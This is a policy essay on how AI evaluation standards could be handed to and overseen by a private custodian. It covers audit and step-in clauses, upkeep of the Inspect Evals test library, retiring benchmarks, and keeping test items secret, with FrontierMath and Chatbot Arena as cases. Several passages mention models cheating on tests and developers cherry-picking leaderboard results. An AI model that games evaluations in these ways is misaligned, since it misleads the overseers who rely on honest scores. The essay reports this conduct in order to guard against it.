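Courts may also want the agency to be able to change a private body's rules. In 2022 another federal appeals court struck down a horse-racing law partly because the supervising agency could only approve or reject the private authority's proposals. Within weeks, Congress gave the agency the power to modify them. The same reasoning could cast doubt on FERC's arrangement with NERC, so it would be safer to copy the SEC's power to amend rules.

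The doctrine's requirements depend on the effect of a test result. The table gives a cautious reading of the cases because no court has applied them to AI testing.

| Effect of the test | What a public agency should keep |
|---|---|
| Companies take it voluntarily and publish the score | Nothing under this doctrine, because the custodian has no public power |
| Government buys only models that pass | The decision to use the test, and to stop using it |
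| A company must pass before it can sell a model | Approval of each version of the standard, with power to amend it |
| A failure takes a model off the market | A decision by the agency before the ban takes effect |

The arrangement in the last row causes a bigger problem for AI than for stockbroking. If officials take six months to review a dangerous result, the model may stay on sale throughout. The custodian could send urgent findings to the agency, which could itself order a temporary halt within a day or two and then hear the company's appeal. Thomas also leaves decisions to suspend a released model to the supervisor.

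A law that requires companies to meet "the custodian's current protocol" would be risky because every later revision would become law without any official approving it. Naming a dated version avoids this, but the agency then has to approve updates quickly or the law will refer to an obsolete test.

Britain has no equivalent constitutional rule, although its courts can review the decisions of a private body that exercises public functions.

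### Credit ratings that issuers bought

Credit-rating agencies before 2008 show what can happen when private judgements carry legal weight and the supervisor can't question them. The agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but from about 1970 they began to charge the companies and banks that issued the debt, probably in part because photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. From 1975 federal rules used ratings from recognised agencies to decide how much capital a brokerage had to hold, and other rules came to rely on them. Investors therefore needed highly rated bonds whether or not they trusted the ratings.

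The system became most dangerous with mortgage securities, where a few banks brought the agencies a lot of business. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most favourable one. Agencies also told banks what a security needed to earn the top grade, triple-A. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, found in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

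Some of the rating agencies' mistakes came from bad models and a fall in house prices that nobody had planned for. But the commission also heard former Moody's staff describe pressure to protect market share. When Congress put the agencies under formal SEC supervision in 2006, it barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods used to produce them.

AI evaluators also depend on a few large companies, and here too outsiders may not discover a bad result until something goes wrong. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says that people will always suspect bias when the company being assessed pays, and he wants accreditors to check the assessors. Fathom adds that nobody has settled who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm.

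The comparison fits the September accord better than a FINRA-style body. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, so it can look for a lenient one, just as banks did. A single custodian that every developer had to use would remove that choice. It could still be lenient with the companies that paid for it, but it wouldn't be competing for their business. Thomas would reduce the remaining pressure to be lenient with a charge on providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers.

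In 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would assign a credit rating agency to each new complex security, much as Garcia and Siegel Singh would assign AI auditors. The final law only told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Companies that already choose their own assessors will usually fight to keep that power, so it is easier to deny it to them from the start.

### Clauses for taking the work back

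Supervision can correct a custodian that wants to do the job, but if the custodian can't or won't do it, government needs step-in rights, which let it take over a service when the operator fails. Britain used a version of this power in November 2009, when National Express gave up its contract for trains between London and Scotland and a state-owned company took over. The same thing happened on that line in 2018 after another operator failed. Trains kept running both times because the government had a company ready, the staff transferred to it, and the failed operators had never owned the track.

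An AI handoff agreement would need the same preparation. The draft clauses below could go in the five-year contract under which government pays the protocol team, so they don't depend on a new law. The first covers audit rights:

> The agency may inspect any record, interview any employee and rerun any test without notice. Each year it reruns at least one third of the custodian's tests, chosen at random, and publishes what it finds.

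Suppose three of the custodian's 24 test results in a year are badly wrong. If the agency reruns four tests chosen at random, it has a 44% chance of picking at least one of the three, and if it reruns eight, the chance is 72%. Eight reruns would cost $640,000 at the custodian's computing costs. Five specialists on the custodian's pay scale would add $1.5 million, bringing the total to about a fifth of the custodian's budget.

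The most likely failure is that the agency saves money by not rerunning the custodian's tests. The right to inspect remains in the contract, but after a few years nobody in government knows how to use it. A published minimum number of reruns would at least make the neglect visible. Reruns also can't reveal a danger that the custodian never tests for, so the agency should spend part of its time on its own tests.

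The second clause sets triggers for intervention:

The agency must open an inquiry if two full reruns confirm a gap in scores, if a serious fault stays uncorrected for 60 days, if a tested company gains control of the custodian, or if the custodian has less than three months of funding left. If the custodian has not solved the problem 60 days later, the agency may appoint a manager or move the work.

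A single gap would be a poor trigger because, even with 200 attempts on each side, chance alone can produce a 10-point gap in nearly 5% of comparisons. With eight reruns a year, that gives a 31% chance of at least one false alarm. If both sides have to repeat the whole test and find the gap again, that yearly chance falls below 2%.

Even with good triggers, officials may hesitate to take over a body whose founding they celebrated, so the clause says they "must" open an inquiry. A government may also invent a fault because a result has embarrassed a company it favours. The contract should therefore require the agency to publish its reasons for a takeover and let an outside panel suspend it for up to 30 days. The panel shouldn't have this power when the custodian has run out of money, because staff may already be leaving.

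The third clause gives government a copy of everything:

The custodian deposits its software, test items, answers, protocols, logs and design records with the agency, and updates the deposit within a week of any change. If the agency takes the work back, it may use these materials or license them to a successor. Every agreement that gives the custodian access to a company's models must let the agency or that successor take the custodian's place.

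A deposit can look complete but be unusable because a password is missing or only one engineer knows a necessary step. The agency should therefore rebuild a test from the deposit once a year, without the custodian's help. It should also keep the secret items on a system that few people can access, since a second copy creates another place from which they could be stolen.

The term on access would be the hardest to negotiate, because developers may not want to promise a successor they don't yet know access to their unreleased models. Without their agreement, the government could recover the test intact but have no unreleased model to run it on. The agency should ask for this term before the handoff, while the companies still want something from the negotiations.

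The last clause fixes a review date:

The agreement ends after five years. An independent reviewer reports after two years and again after four, and the agency then renews the agreement or invites other bidders. If the agency makes no decision, the custodian continues for one year while the agency runs an open competition.

NERC has to report on its performance to FERC every five years. FERC has asked for improvements but has never withdrawn NERC's recognition, which would be difficult because no other organisation is ready to run the standards for the whole American grid. A custodian of AI evaluation standards could become equally hard to replace if its staff are the only people who know how to run the tests. Government could pay a second team, perhaps at a university, to run part of the protocol each year. That team could then bid for the work or fill in if government took the task back.

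The early review is there because AI can change a lot in five years. Nguyen and colleagues think any standards body should describe its first evaluations as provisional and regularly revise its methods as the science improves. After two years, a reviewer may find that the custodian has met every term of a contract written for models that are no longer used. The agency and the custodian should then be able to rewrite the contract's technical schedules without reopening the clauses on money, audit and takeover.

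## Keeping tests working, current and honestly retired

A contract can require a custodian to look after its tests, but AI tests stop working even when nobody edits them, because the software they depend on changes and models improve until nearly every score is close to the maximum. Inspect Evals, a free library of AI tests that began at AISI, shows how much work they take to maintain. It is also the closest thing so far to a handoff of AI tests from a government institute to an outside body.

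### From AISI to Generality Labs

The library began in May 2024 as a set of examples for Inspect, AISI's software for running tests. That November, Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* presented it as a joint project with Arcadia Impact in London and the Vector Institute in Canada. Until then, organisations usually wrote their own code to run the same published benchmarks, which duplicated work and left few outsiders reviewing any one version. The library offered a shared version that anyone could run with a single command.

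From January 2025, AISI paid Arcadia to manage the library. Volunteers wrote much of the code, and Arcadia organised some of them into five-week groups, with one manager for every five to ten engineers. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) report in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that AISI paid for maintenance, while Open Philanthropy, a foundation, paid to coordinate the volunteers.

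Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, had taken over the Inspect Evals library by 25 September 2026, according to that day's release page, *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026). The exact date of the change is unclear. Jay Bailey, the library's technical lead, wrote in a forum comment no later than April 2026 that Arcadia still ran it under contract to AISI and was restructuring. Generality Labs may have come out of that restructuring. The library's pages give no reason for the move and no current source of funding, which is a poor start for a library that government testers rely on.

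AISI is still part of the arrangement. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the page for a release in late November, lists AISI as the author, and the code is in a UK government account on the hosting site GitHub. So AISI could probably appoint another maintainer and keep the library's name and address, which is the kind of protection the internet community arranged for IANA.

Inspect itself is separate software with a different team. Its official documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, credits AISI and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and was on AISI's staff when the library launched, is now a founder at Meridian, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. So at least one person at Meridian knows the software's faults. While AISI's name remains on Inspect, it is more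 accurate to call the development shared, although IT Brief New Zealand describes Meridian as the host.

Meridian's role is growing. In May 2026 Anthropic gave it control of the development of Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, so that no single AI company would run it. Many testers now depend on Inspect. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its testing platform on top of Inspect.

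This avoids a lot of duplicated engineering, but a mistake in shared software reaches everyone who uses it. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for the library. Inspect also changes often. The release history in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) shows 93 versions between January and late September 2026, or about one every three days. Someone has to check that the tests still behave the same way as Inspect changes.

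### The shortage of autumn 2025

By September 2025 the library had more than 90 tests and a growing number of users and contributors. Arcadia Impact asked AISI to double its capacity from 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0. AISI's budget was tight, and a new requirement took 20% value-added tax out of the contract sum, so capacity fell instead.

| September to November 2025 | Requested or needed | Available |
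|---|---|---|
| Money | £90,000 | £53,000 |
| Full-time staff | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Engineering hours, apparently per week | At least 68 | Under 45 |

The 68-hour figure came from Arcadia's records of past work. Arcadia had promised a first response to bug reports and proposed code changes within three days, and follow-up responses on code changes within 24 hours. With 68 hours, it expected to meet these targets a little over 80% of the time. That estimate did not allow for growth or for urgent requests from important users, some of whom needed an answer within a day.

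Arcadia was asking for money, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. Some contributors, in statements it collected for the request, praised how quickly the team reviewed their work. But the complaints came from people with no stake in Arcadia's budget. Six AISI staff and two from CAISI sent detailed feedback. Users didn't trust the library's versions of some tests, so they repeated the checks themselves. Some tests crashed. Others ran but gave wrong scores, which was harder to notice, because a tool was badly configured or a model had cheated. An update to software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many AI datasets, stopped some tests from working.

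Arcadia asked for $50,000 (about £37,000) on Manifund, a site where individual grant-makers choose projects, and got it. Two of those grant-makers, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, said a larger funder should take over. The UK AI Security Institute could have afforded to, since it says its funding is £66 million a year, or about £37,000 every five hours. The work probably lacked a larger funder because nobody with control of a large budget was responsible for maintenance.

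At the full £90,000 a quarter, the library would cost £360,000 a year. Divided among 90 tests, that is £4,000 per test per year (author's arithmetic; Arcadia published no such figure). The average hides large differences, because a multiple-choice quiz needs little attention and an agent test with its own simulated computers needs a lot. It also leaves out:

- the cost of inventing the tests in the first place;
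- volunteers' time, and the checks that users run for themselves;
- most of the cost of running models, especially to re-score old results;
- the upkeep of Inspect;
- security for secret test items, since the library's tests are public.

The custodian in the earlier budget would spend $80,000 on computing to run one model through its cyber range once. Maintaining a public test for a year costs less than a tenth of that, so planners can afford maintenance if they give it its own budget line.

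### A register of other people's tests

By spring 2026 the library had more than 120 tests in one software package, and the maintainers no longer thought they could keep it working. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes two problems. Tests in one package have to share supporting software, so they conflict when one needs an old version of a component and another needs a new one. Users also wanted reliable tests, but reviewing every submission thoroughly took so long that it discouraged contributors.

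Since 8 May 2026, the library has accepted no new test code. Contributors keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. Users install each new test separately, so an update to one can't break another. The older tests stay in the library.

This changes quality control a great deal. Under the earlier system, maintainers ran leading models on part of each new test and compared the scores with published ones. They investigated any gap of more than five percentage points. Such gaps were common because researchers often don't publish their exact settings. The check was also limited, because contributors who couldn't afford a full run used a sample that cost up to $100 or covered 10 to 20% of the questions.

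To be listed, a test must now use Inspect, mark its tasks so that Inspect can find them, include a standard installation file, and fix the exact version of any outside data. Meeting these four technical requirements doesn't show that the answers are right. The maintainers run further checks, but most of the results only inform users and don't block a listing. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the old code standards are "no longer enforced here", though contributors can use them to review their own work. The maintainers are considering a minimum standard for future listings.

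The maintainers cite Helm, a tool for installing software, which also replaced an overgrown central collection with a register. The comparison holds for the engineering problem, but people usually notice when software fails to install, while a faulty AI test can produce believable scores for months.

A small team had few better options, but the register is on a site with a government name, so some readers will treat a listing as approval. The maintainers could reduce this risk by showing, beside each test's name, which checks it failed and when somebody last ran it successfully.

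By September the maintainers were also accepting code changes to the older tests only from people they had approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload logs as evidence. This saves reviewing time but leaves fewer people to do the repairs.

### Whether outside authors will maintain their tests

The register works only if the people who write tests keep them in order, and the available evidence suggests that most won't.

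*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 medical benchmarks for language models against 46 criteria. An AI model first scored each benchmark from its paper and documentation, and three researchers with experience in clinical computing corrected the scores. The study found that 45 benchmarks had no clear maintenance plan and 35 had no public channel for feedback, although 55 had public data or code. The reviewers saw only public material, so some teams may have been fixing errors without a published plan. The AI's scores may also have influenced the reviewers.

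A catalogue of AI safety benchmarks gives a rough idea of how well developers maintain them, whatever they promised. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and classes the GitHub repositories of 137 (70%) as stale, along with 96 datasets on Hugging Face. These counts depend on how long a project must go unchanged to be classed as stale, and a small, correct dataset may not need changes. But a benchmark that runs on current models usually does, as Arcadia's experience shows.

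*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the neglect. It reports interviews of about an hour each, held between November 2025 and January 2026, with five developers of safety benchmarks, four of whom then worked in industry. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset when he published it and treated replacement as a recurring cost. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and didn't plan to.

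One of those four had meant to keep improving his benchmark, but he never found out whether anyone used it. Another needed new data that was hard to get. The developers in industry relied on internal tests, not published benchmarks, for their own companies' safety decisions. Their teams kept updating these tests in response to user logs, complaints and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

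We can't tell how common any of this is from five people found through the researchers' contacts and social media. They also worked on subjects such as mental health and bias, and developers of cyber or biological tests might behave differently. Their reasons are believable, though, and one is easy to address. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information on who uses a benchmark and pass it to the developers. A register could do some of this by telling each author how often people run the test and which faults they report.

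Many benchmarks are probably not worth maintaining. Solanke puts only seven of the 195 in the top tier, which is for benchmarks that have become community standards or attracted many citations. Maintaining all 195 at £4,000 each would cost £780,000 a year, and much of that would go on tests that hardly anyone needs. A custodian should choose a small number to maintain well and label the rest as unmaintained.

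### Fault reports and version numbers

For the tests it maintains, a custodian can borrow Inspect Evals' system for reporting faults. Anyone can submit a report with a log that shows the problem, and the custodian replies within three days. If the fault could change scores, the custodian should immediately put a warning beside the published results. Companies have little reason to report faults that favour them, so the custodian's staff also need to read the logs of successful attempts, where cheating and overly generous scoring show up.

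Repairing a test can make new scores incomparable with old ones, so users need to know which version produced each score. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* sets out a two-part label, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect results, such as a new prompt, a corrected answer or a different scoring rule. The letter advances when a change affects only how people run the test. Scores from 3-A can therefore still be compared with scores from 3-B, but may not be comparable with scores from 4-A.

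The label covers only the test, but the software that runs it can also change a score. Inspect's logs record the versions of both the library and Inspect, and a custodian should publish both with every result. A government threshold tied to a dated version of a test should also name these software versions.

### Re-scoring old results

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example using MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. In its illustrative scores, GPT-4o gets 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 gets 95.5% on version 4. The maintainers made a real change between those versions, in February 2026, when they raised the time limit for each task to six minutes. GPT-5 may have scored higher only because it had more time.

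The custodian can run the old model on the new version or the new model on the old version. In the example, either choice shrinks the gap from 4.6 points to between 3 and 4. Even the original gap was too small to mean much, because the combined standard error, a measure of how far chance moves the difference, was about 7.5 points.

Running old models on the new version gives better information, because the new version has fewer faults. But companies withdraw old models, and then nobody outside the company can run them. The custodian should therefore keep a working copy of each old version and test a few models on both versions whenever the number in the label changes. For the cyber range, testing three models would cost $240,000 in computing, compared with $960,000 for all 12.

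This comparison is more precise if the custodian looks at each item separately. Abbas and colleagues recommend this approach for comparing two models, and it works equally well for two versions of a test:

standard error = standard deviation of the item-by-item differences ÷ √(number of items)

Suppose the public coding benchmark has 500 bugs and the custodian rewrites some of its automatic checks. A model solves 310 bugs under the old version and 325 under the new one. It passes on 25 bugs it used to fail and fails on 10 it used to pass, so its score rises by three percentage points. The item-by-item method gives a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95% range of 0.7 to 5.3, so the new version is probably a little easier for this model. If the custodian compared only the two totals, the range would be −3 to +9, and it couldn't tell whether the difficulty had changed.

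The custodian shouldn't then add three points to every old score, because the new checks may help one model much more than another. For the same reason, it needs to run the comparison on several models. The method also covers only items that appear in both versions.

### Recognising saturation

Three of the five developers that Li and colleagues interviewed described saturation, when most leading models score near the top, as a common reason to abandon a benchmark.

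A custodian can look for this before scores reach 100%. If two models solve 94% and 96% of the 500 bugs, the difference could easily be chance. And if 15 of the bugs have faulty checks that no correct repair can pass, only five of the better model's 20 failures reveal a real weakness. A developer could then gain more by guessing how the faulty checks work than by improving its model.

A test of dangerous abilities is still informative after it saturates. When every leading model completes all 30 steps of a cyber range, the range can't show which is most dangerous, but the public still needs to know that all of them can do it. The range also remains useful for testing smaller models and those that anyone can download, which may reach the same level a year later. Similarly, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests can still reveal when a new model behaves worse than its predecessors,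 even if all the current ones pass.

### A retirement rule and a successor

Li and colleagues point out that AI has no established norms for retiring a benchmark. They want researchers and companies to agree on conditions for doing so, which could include saturation, a change in how people define what the test measures, and a growing difference between test questions and real use. The custodian should settle these conditions before it sees any results, because a company will want to keep a test it does well on and drop one that embarrasses it.

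The rule below adapts those conditions. Its deadlines are suggestions. It leaves out leaked test items, which need separate defences.

| Condition | What the custodian does |
|---|---|
| A fault that changes scores remains after 30 days | Suspends the test and marks the affected results |
| The test has had no named maintainer for 60 days | Labels it unmaintained and publishes no new scores |
| The test can't separate the leading models in two successive rounds | Stops ranking models with it, but may keep it as a minimum check |
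| Outside experts find that its tasks no longer resemble real use | Rewrites or retires it |
| Its expiry date arrives | Retires it unless the board votes to renew it |

The last condition would be dangerous for tests such as the cyber range. On a board that needs 10 of 15 votes, six members could end an embarrassing test by refusing to renew it. A test of dangerous abilities should therefore continue past its expiry date until a successor is running. A coding benchmark can lapse, since other people can copy it and keep running it.

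Custodians have their own reasons to delay retiring tests. AISI and the library's maintainers advertise more than 200 ready-made tests, and honest retirement would reduce that number. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* treats removing a test as a breaking change, which requires raising the first number of the whole package's version. In late November 2026 the package was still on version 0.30.0, so the maintainers apparently hadn't used that procedure yet.

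When the custodian retires a test, it can leave the code, public items and past scores in place, and add the date, the reason and the last version it trusts. Researchers can then still check old claims, and a company that advertises a score from a retired test would be easy to catch.

Building a test's successor takes the most planning. Suppose a new cyber range takes nine months to build, and the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. That length grows almost fivefold in nine months (2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8), so the custodian has to start building while the hardest task in the current range is still about five times longer than any that models can complete. At that point the current range looks far too hard to need replacing, so the custodian will struggle to fund a new one unless its budget already includes a successor for every major test.

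The custodian should name the successor test publicly and run both tests on the same models for at least two rounds. The results help officials convert a threshold from the old test to the new one. If models that complete 20 of the 30 steps in the old range typically complete 12 of 40 in the new one, 12 is a reasonable starting point. Officials still have to decide whether those 12 steps represent the same danger, because the new range may require different skills.

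Sometimes the old test will fail before its replacement is ready. The custodian should then announce that it has no valid measure of the ability the test covered, and give a date for the replacement. Otherwise, governments and buyers may keep quoting the last score as if it described the latest models.

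## Keeping test items secret and the process open

Scores from even a well-maintained test mean little if developers have already seen the questions. If the custodian publishes every item, anyone can find a wrong answer or a badly written question. But published items can end up in the web pages developers use to train their next models, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. If the custodian keeps the items secret, the test stays useful for longer, but the public has to trust that the questions are sound and that no company got an early look.

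Test questions are also harder to keep secret than the material in NIST's face recognition tests, because the custodian usually has to send them to the tested company's servers every time it runs the test.

### How a test loses its value

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this conflict into equations. They start with a single score:

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε* ÷ *B*

Here *s* is an AI system's score and *q* is its true quality, which nobody can observe directly. Bias, *ξ*, is any predictable gap between the two, such as a boost from leaked questions. Random noise is *ε*, and *B* is the benchmark's validity, or how well it separates the best systems. The noise in a score has a standard deviation of *σ* ÷ *B*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of *ε*, so scores get noisier as validity falls.

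Validity is a sum over all the items:

*B* = sum of *ω* × *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Each item has a weight *ω*, a difficulty *θ* and an exposure *z*, which runs from 0 (developers can't predict the item) to 1 (they can predict it fully). The function *φ* peaks when *θ* equals *c*, the capability of the best systems, because an item that every system solves, or that every system fails, can't separate them. An item with *z* = 0.6 keeps 40% of its value. Exposure can rise without a leak, since a developer can train on questions that closely resemble the real ones.

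A last equation follows validity from one period to the next:

next *B* = (1 − *δ*) × current *B* + *A*

The share of validity lost in each period is *δ*, and *A* is what the custodian adds back by writing and checking new items. Esposito and Zhang assume that these depend on the following:

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect on validity |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Capability of the best systems | Lowers it by raising *δ* |
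| *z* | Exposure, here for the whole set of items | Lowers it by raising *δ* |
| *τ*(items) | Openness about live items | Lowers it by raising *z* |
| *H* | Access to expert question writers | Raises it through *A* |
| *I* | Money spent on renewal | Raises it through *A* |
| *a* | Accountability of the custodian | Raises it through *A* |
| *τ*(procedure) | Openness about governance, methods, question writers' credentials and checks for leaks | Raises it through *a* |
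| *χ* | Independence from the tested companies | Raises it through *a* |

Openness about items therefore makes a test wear out faster, while openness about procedure helps to renew it.

An example with invented values shows how the two interact. Each period lasts six months and *B* starts at 1. Suppose *δ* is 0.2 with secret items and 0.5 with public ones, and *A* is 0.2 with an open procedure and 0.08 with a closed one. With public items and an open procedure, *B* falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.7 in the first six months. It then keeps falling toward *A* ÷ *δ* = 0.4, the level at which losses equal additions.

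| Items | Procedure | *B* after six months | *B* after a year | Long-run *B* | Long-run noise if *σ* is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Open | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 points |
| Secret | Closed | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 12.5 points |
| Public | Open | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 12.5 points |
| Public | Closed | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 31 points |

If one system is truly ten points better than another, it will still score lower than the other about 8% of the time when *B* is 1, and about 29% of the time when *B* is 0.4. With these values, a secretive custodian that also keeps its test items secret ends up no better off than one that publishes everything, though the decline takes longer.

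Esposito and Zhang assumed the direction of each effect and didn't measure its size. They have pay data from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and testing. The premium over workers' usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports their view that hard questions are expensive to write, but it has no bearing on transparency. They also leave open how much reported progress comes from contaminated items.

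The link from open procedure to renewal is the least certain, because publishing a rulebook doesn't produce new questions. It might persuade funders and experts to help, but that would need testing. The equations also leave out one benefit of publishing items, that outsiders find mistakes in them. The history of FrontierMath suggests this omission matters a lot.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, the nonprofit research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that could take specialists hours or days to solve. Contributors signed nondisclosure agreements and couldn't send problems by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while Fortune (2025) reported that models such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored less than 2%.

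Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper that same day. Most outsiders learned what the support involved only in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor wrote a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the questions and solutions for most of them. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

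Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented disclosure. That explains why Epoch didn't tell the public. However, Epoch later said it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it had told only some of them.

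Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and hadn't seen a separate held-out set. But at about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that Epoch was still developing that set. Epoch planned to include 50 problems and give OpenAI the questions without the solutions.

A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't prevent a developer from using them to guide a model's development, as commenters on the contractor's post pointed out. A developer with the questions and answers can run every experimental version of the model on them and keep the changes that raise the score.

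Branford and Kraft think the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. It certainly damaged trust, but the evidence that it inflated OpenAI's scores is weak. In April 2025, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that o3 had scored lower in Epoch's own test than in OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI's score may have been higher because it used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems.

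Results on Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added later, are more useful. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and that Epoch held back the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved, at least once, five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see (11%). Cheating should have produced the opposite pattern, although eight solved problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage from access.

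Even a held-out set of 50 problems would miss a lot. If a model solves about a quarter of all problems, its scores on those 50 and on 250 others could differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance alone.

Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025) conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access to part of FrontierMath had "diminished confidence" in results for OpenAI's models. Epoch promised to own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access and name funders before release. When xAI later paid for an evaluation, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had signed no nondisclosure agreement. However, OpenAI kept its exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

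In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a month later Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, and people had been quoting the scores for a year and a half.

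Publishing an item doesn't guarantee that someone will catch its errors. One of FrontierMath's few public problems contained a mistake that Epoch fixed only after about 11 months. But far fewer people could check the problems that were kept secret.

Secrecy also did not keep FrontierMath hard. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was solving 87% of the main set and 88% of Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

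Some newer mathematics tests don't rely on long-term secrecy. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems that were unsolved as of August. They are written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Tests like this have no answer key to leak, but a problem loses its value once someone publishes a solution.

First Proof (2026) uses fresh research problems instead. In October its organisers gave five AI systems ten problems, and thirty experts graded the anonymised answers over two days. The organisers then published the problems, solutions, code, referee reports and logs, which gives outsiders almost everything they could want. But ten problems give only a rough score, and a custodian can't practically discard a cyber range after one use if it took nine months to build.

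### Private attempts at a public ranking

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. New prompts arrive all the time, so there is no fixed set of questions to steal. A company can still gain an advantage if the site lets it make more attempts than its rivals.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues combined records of 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies could test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. In samples from January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

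To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A company that can publish only the higher score gains from luck as well as from any real difference between versions.

More attempts also bring developers more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they trained models on different amounts of Arena data, raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a related fixed test, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

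Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The operators, who now call the site Arena, replied that their rules on testing before release had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit several versions. Cohere itself had tested nine versions in early 2025. Arena also pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

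The two sides differ most on how large an advantage private testing gives. Arena estimates about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another they report about 50 points from testing 20. Those figures can't come from the same assumptions, so Arena is right to distrust them. Its complaint that they undercounted open models is weaker, because the paper's separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to the 40.9% Arena reports.

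New votes remove the luck in a score but not the effect of tuning. A version that wins because voters like its style will keep winning, even if it is no better at anything else. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that Arena's first reply didn't address the point about cherry-picking, and that hiding the other scores deprives the public of useful information. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

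Arena promised to mark retired models. It also promised to label a score "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten versions at once, and to keep the label until 2,000 new votes came in after release. A company could avoid the label by testing exactly ten. Singh and colleagues would set a public limit on how many versions a company can test at once, such as three, and publish every score permanently. Publishing every score is the better remedy because it removes most of the reward for testing another version. A custodian could withhold the scores of unreleased versions until the company launches the product, then publish them together.

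### Who may see live items

For a secret coding test or a cyber range, the custodian should show each question writer only their own items and give only a few staff access to the full set. Board members and funders don't need access, because they can vote on rules and budgets without reading the questions. Tested companies should get the same public samples as everyone else. If a company needs to see a live item to dispute a score, the custodian should retire that item afterwards.

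Running a test still sends its items to the developer's servers. The access agreement should bar the developer from storing prompts or answers and let an outside auditor check its systems. The custodian can avoid some of this risk with open-weight models, which can run on servers the developer doesn't control. Epoch AI ran a DeepSeek model on another firm's servers for data security, but frequent errors there forced it to use a random sample of 100 problems.

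Software should record who opens or sends each test item, when and why, and who receives it. A separate organisation should keep a copy of this log so that staff can't edit it unnoticed. The custodian could also give each recipient a slightly different version of the items, for example with different file names. If one version turns up online, staff will know which recipient to investigate first.

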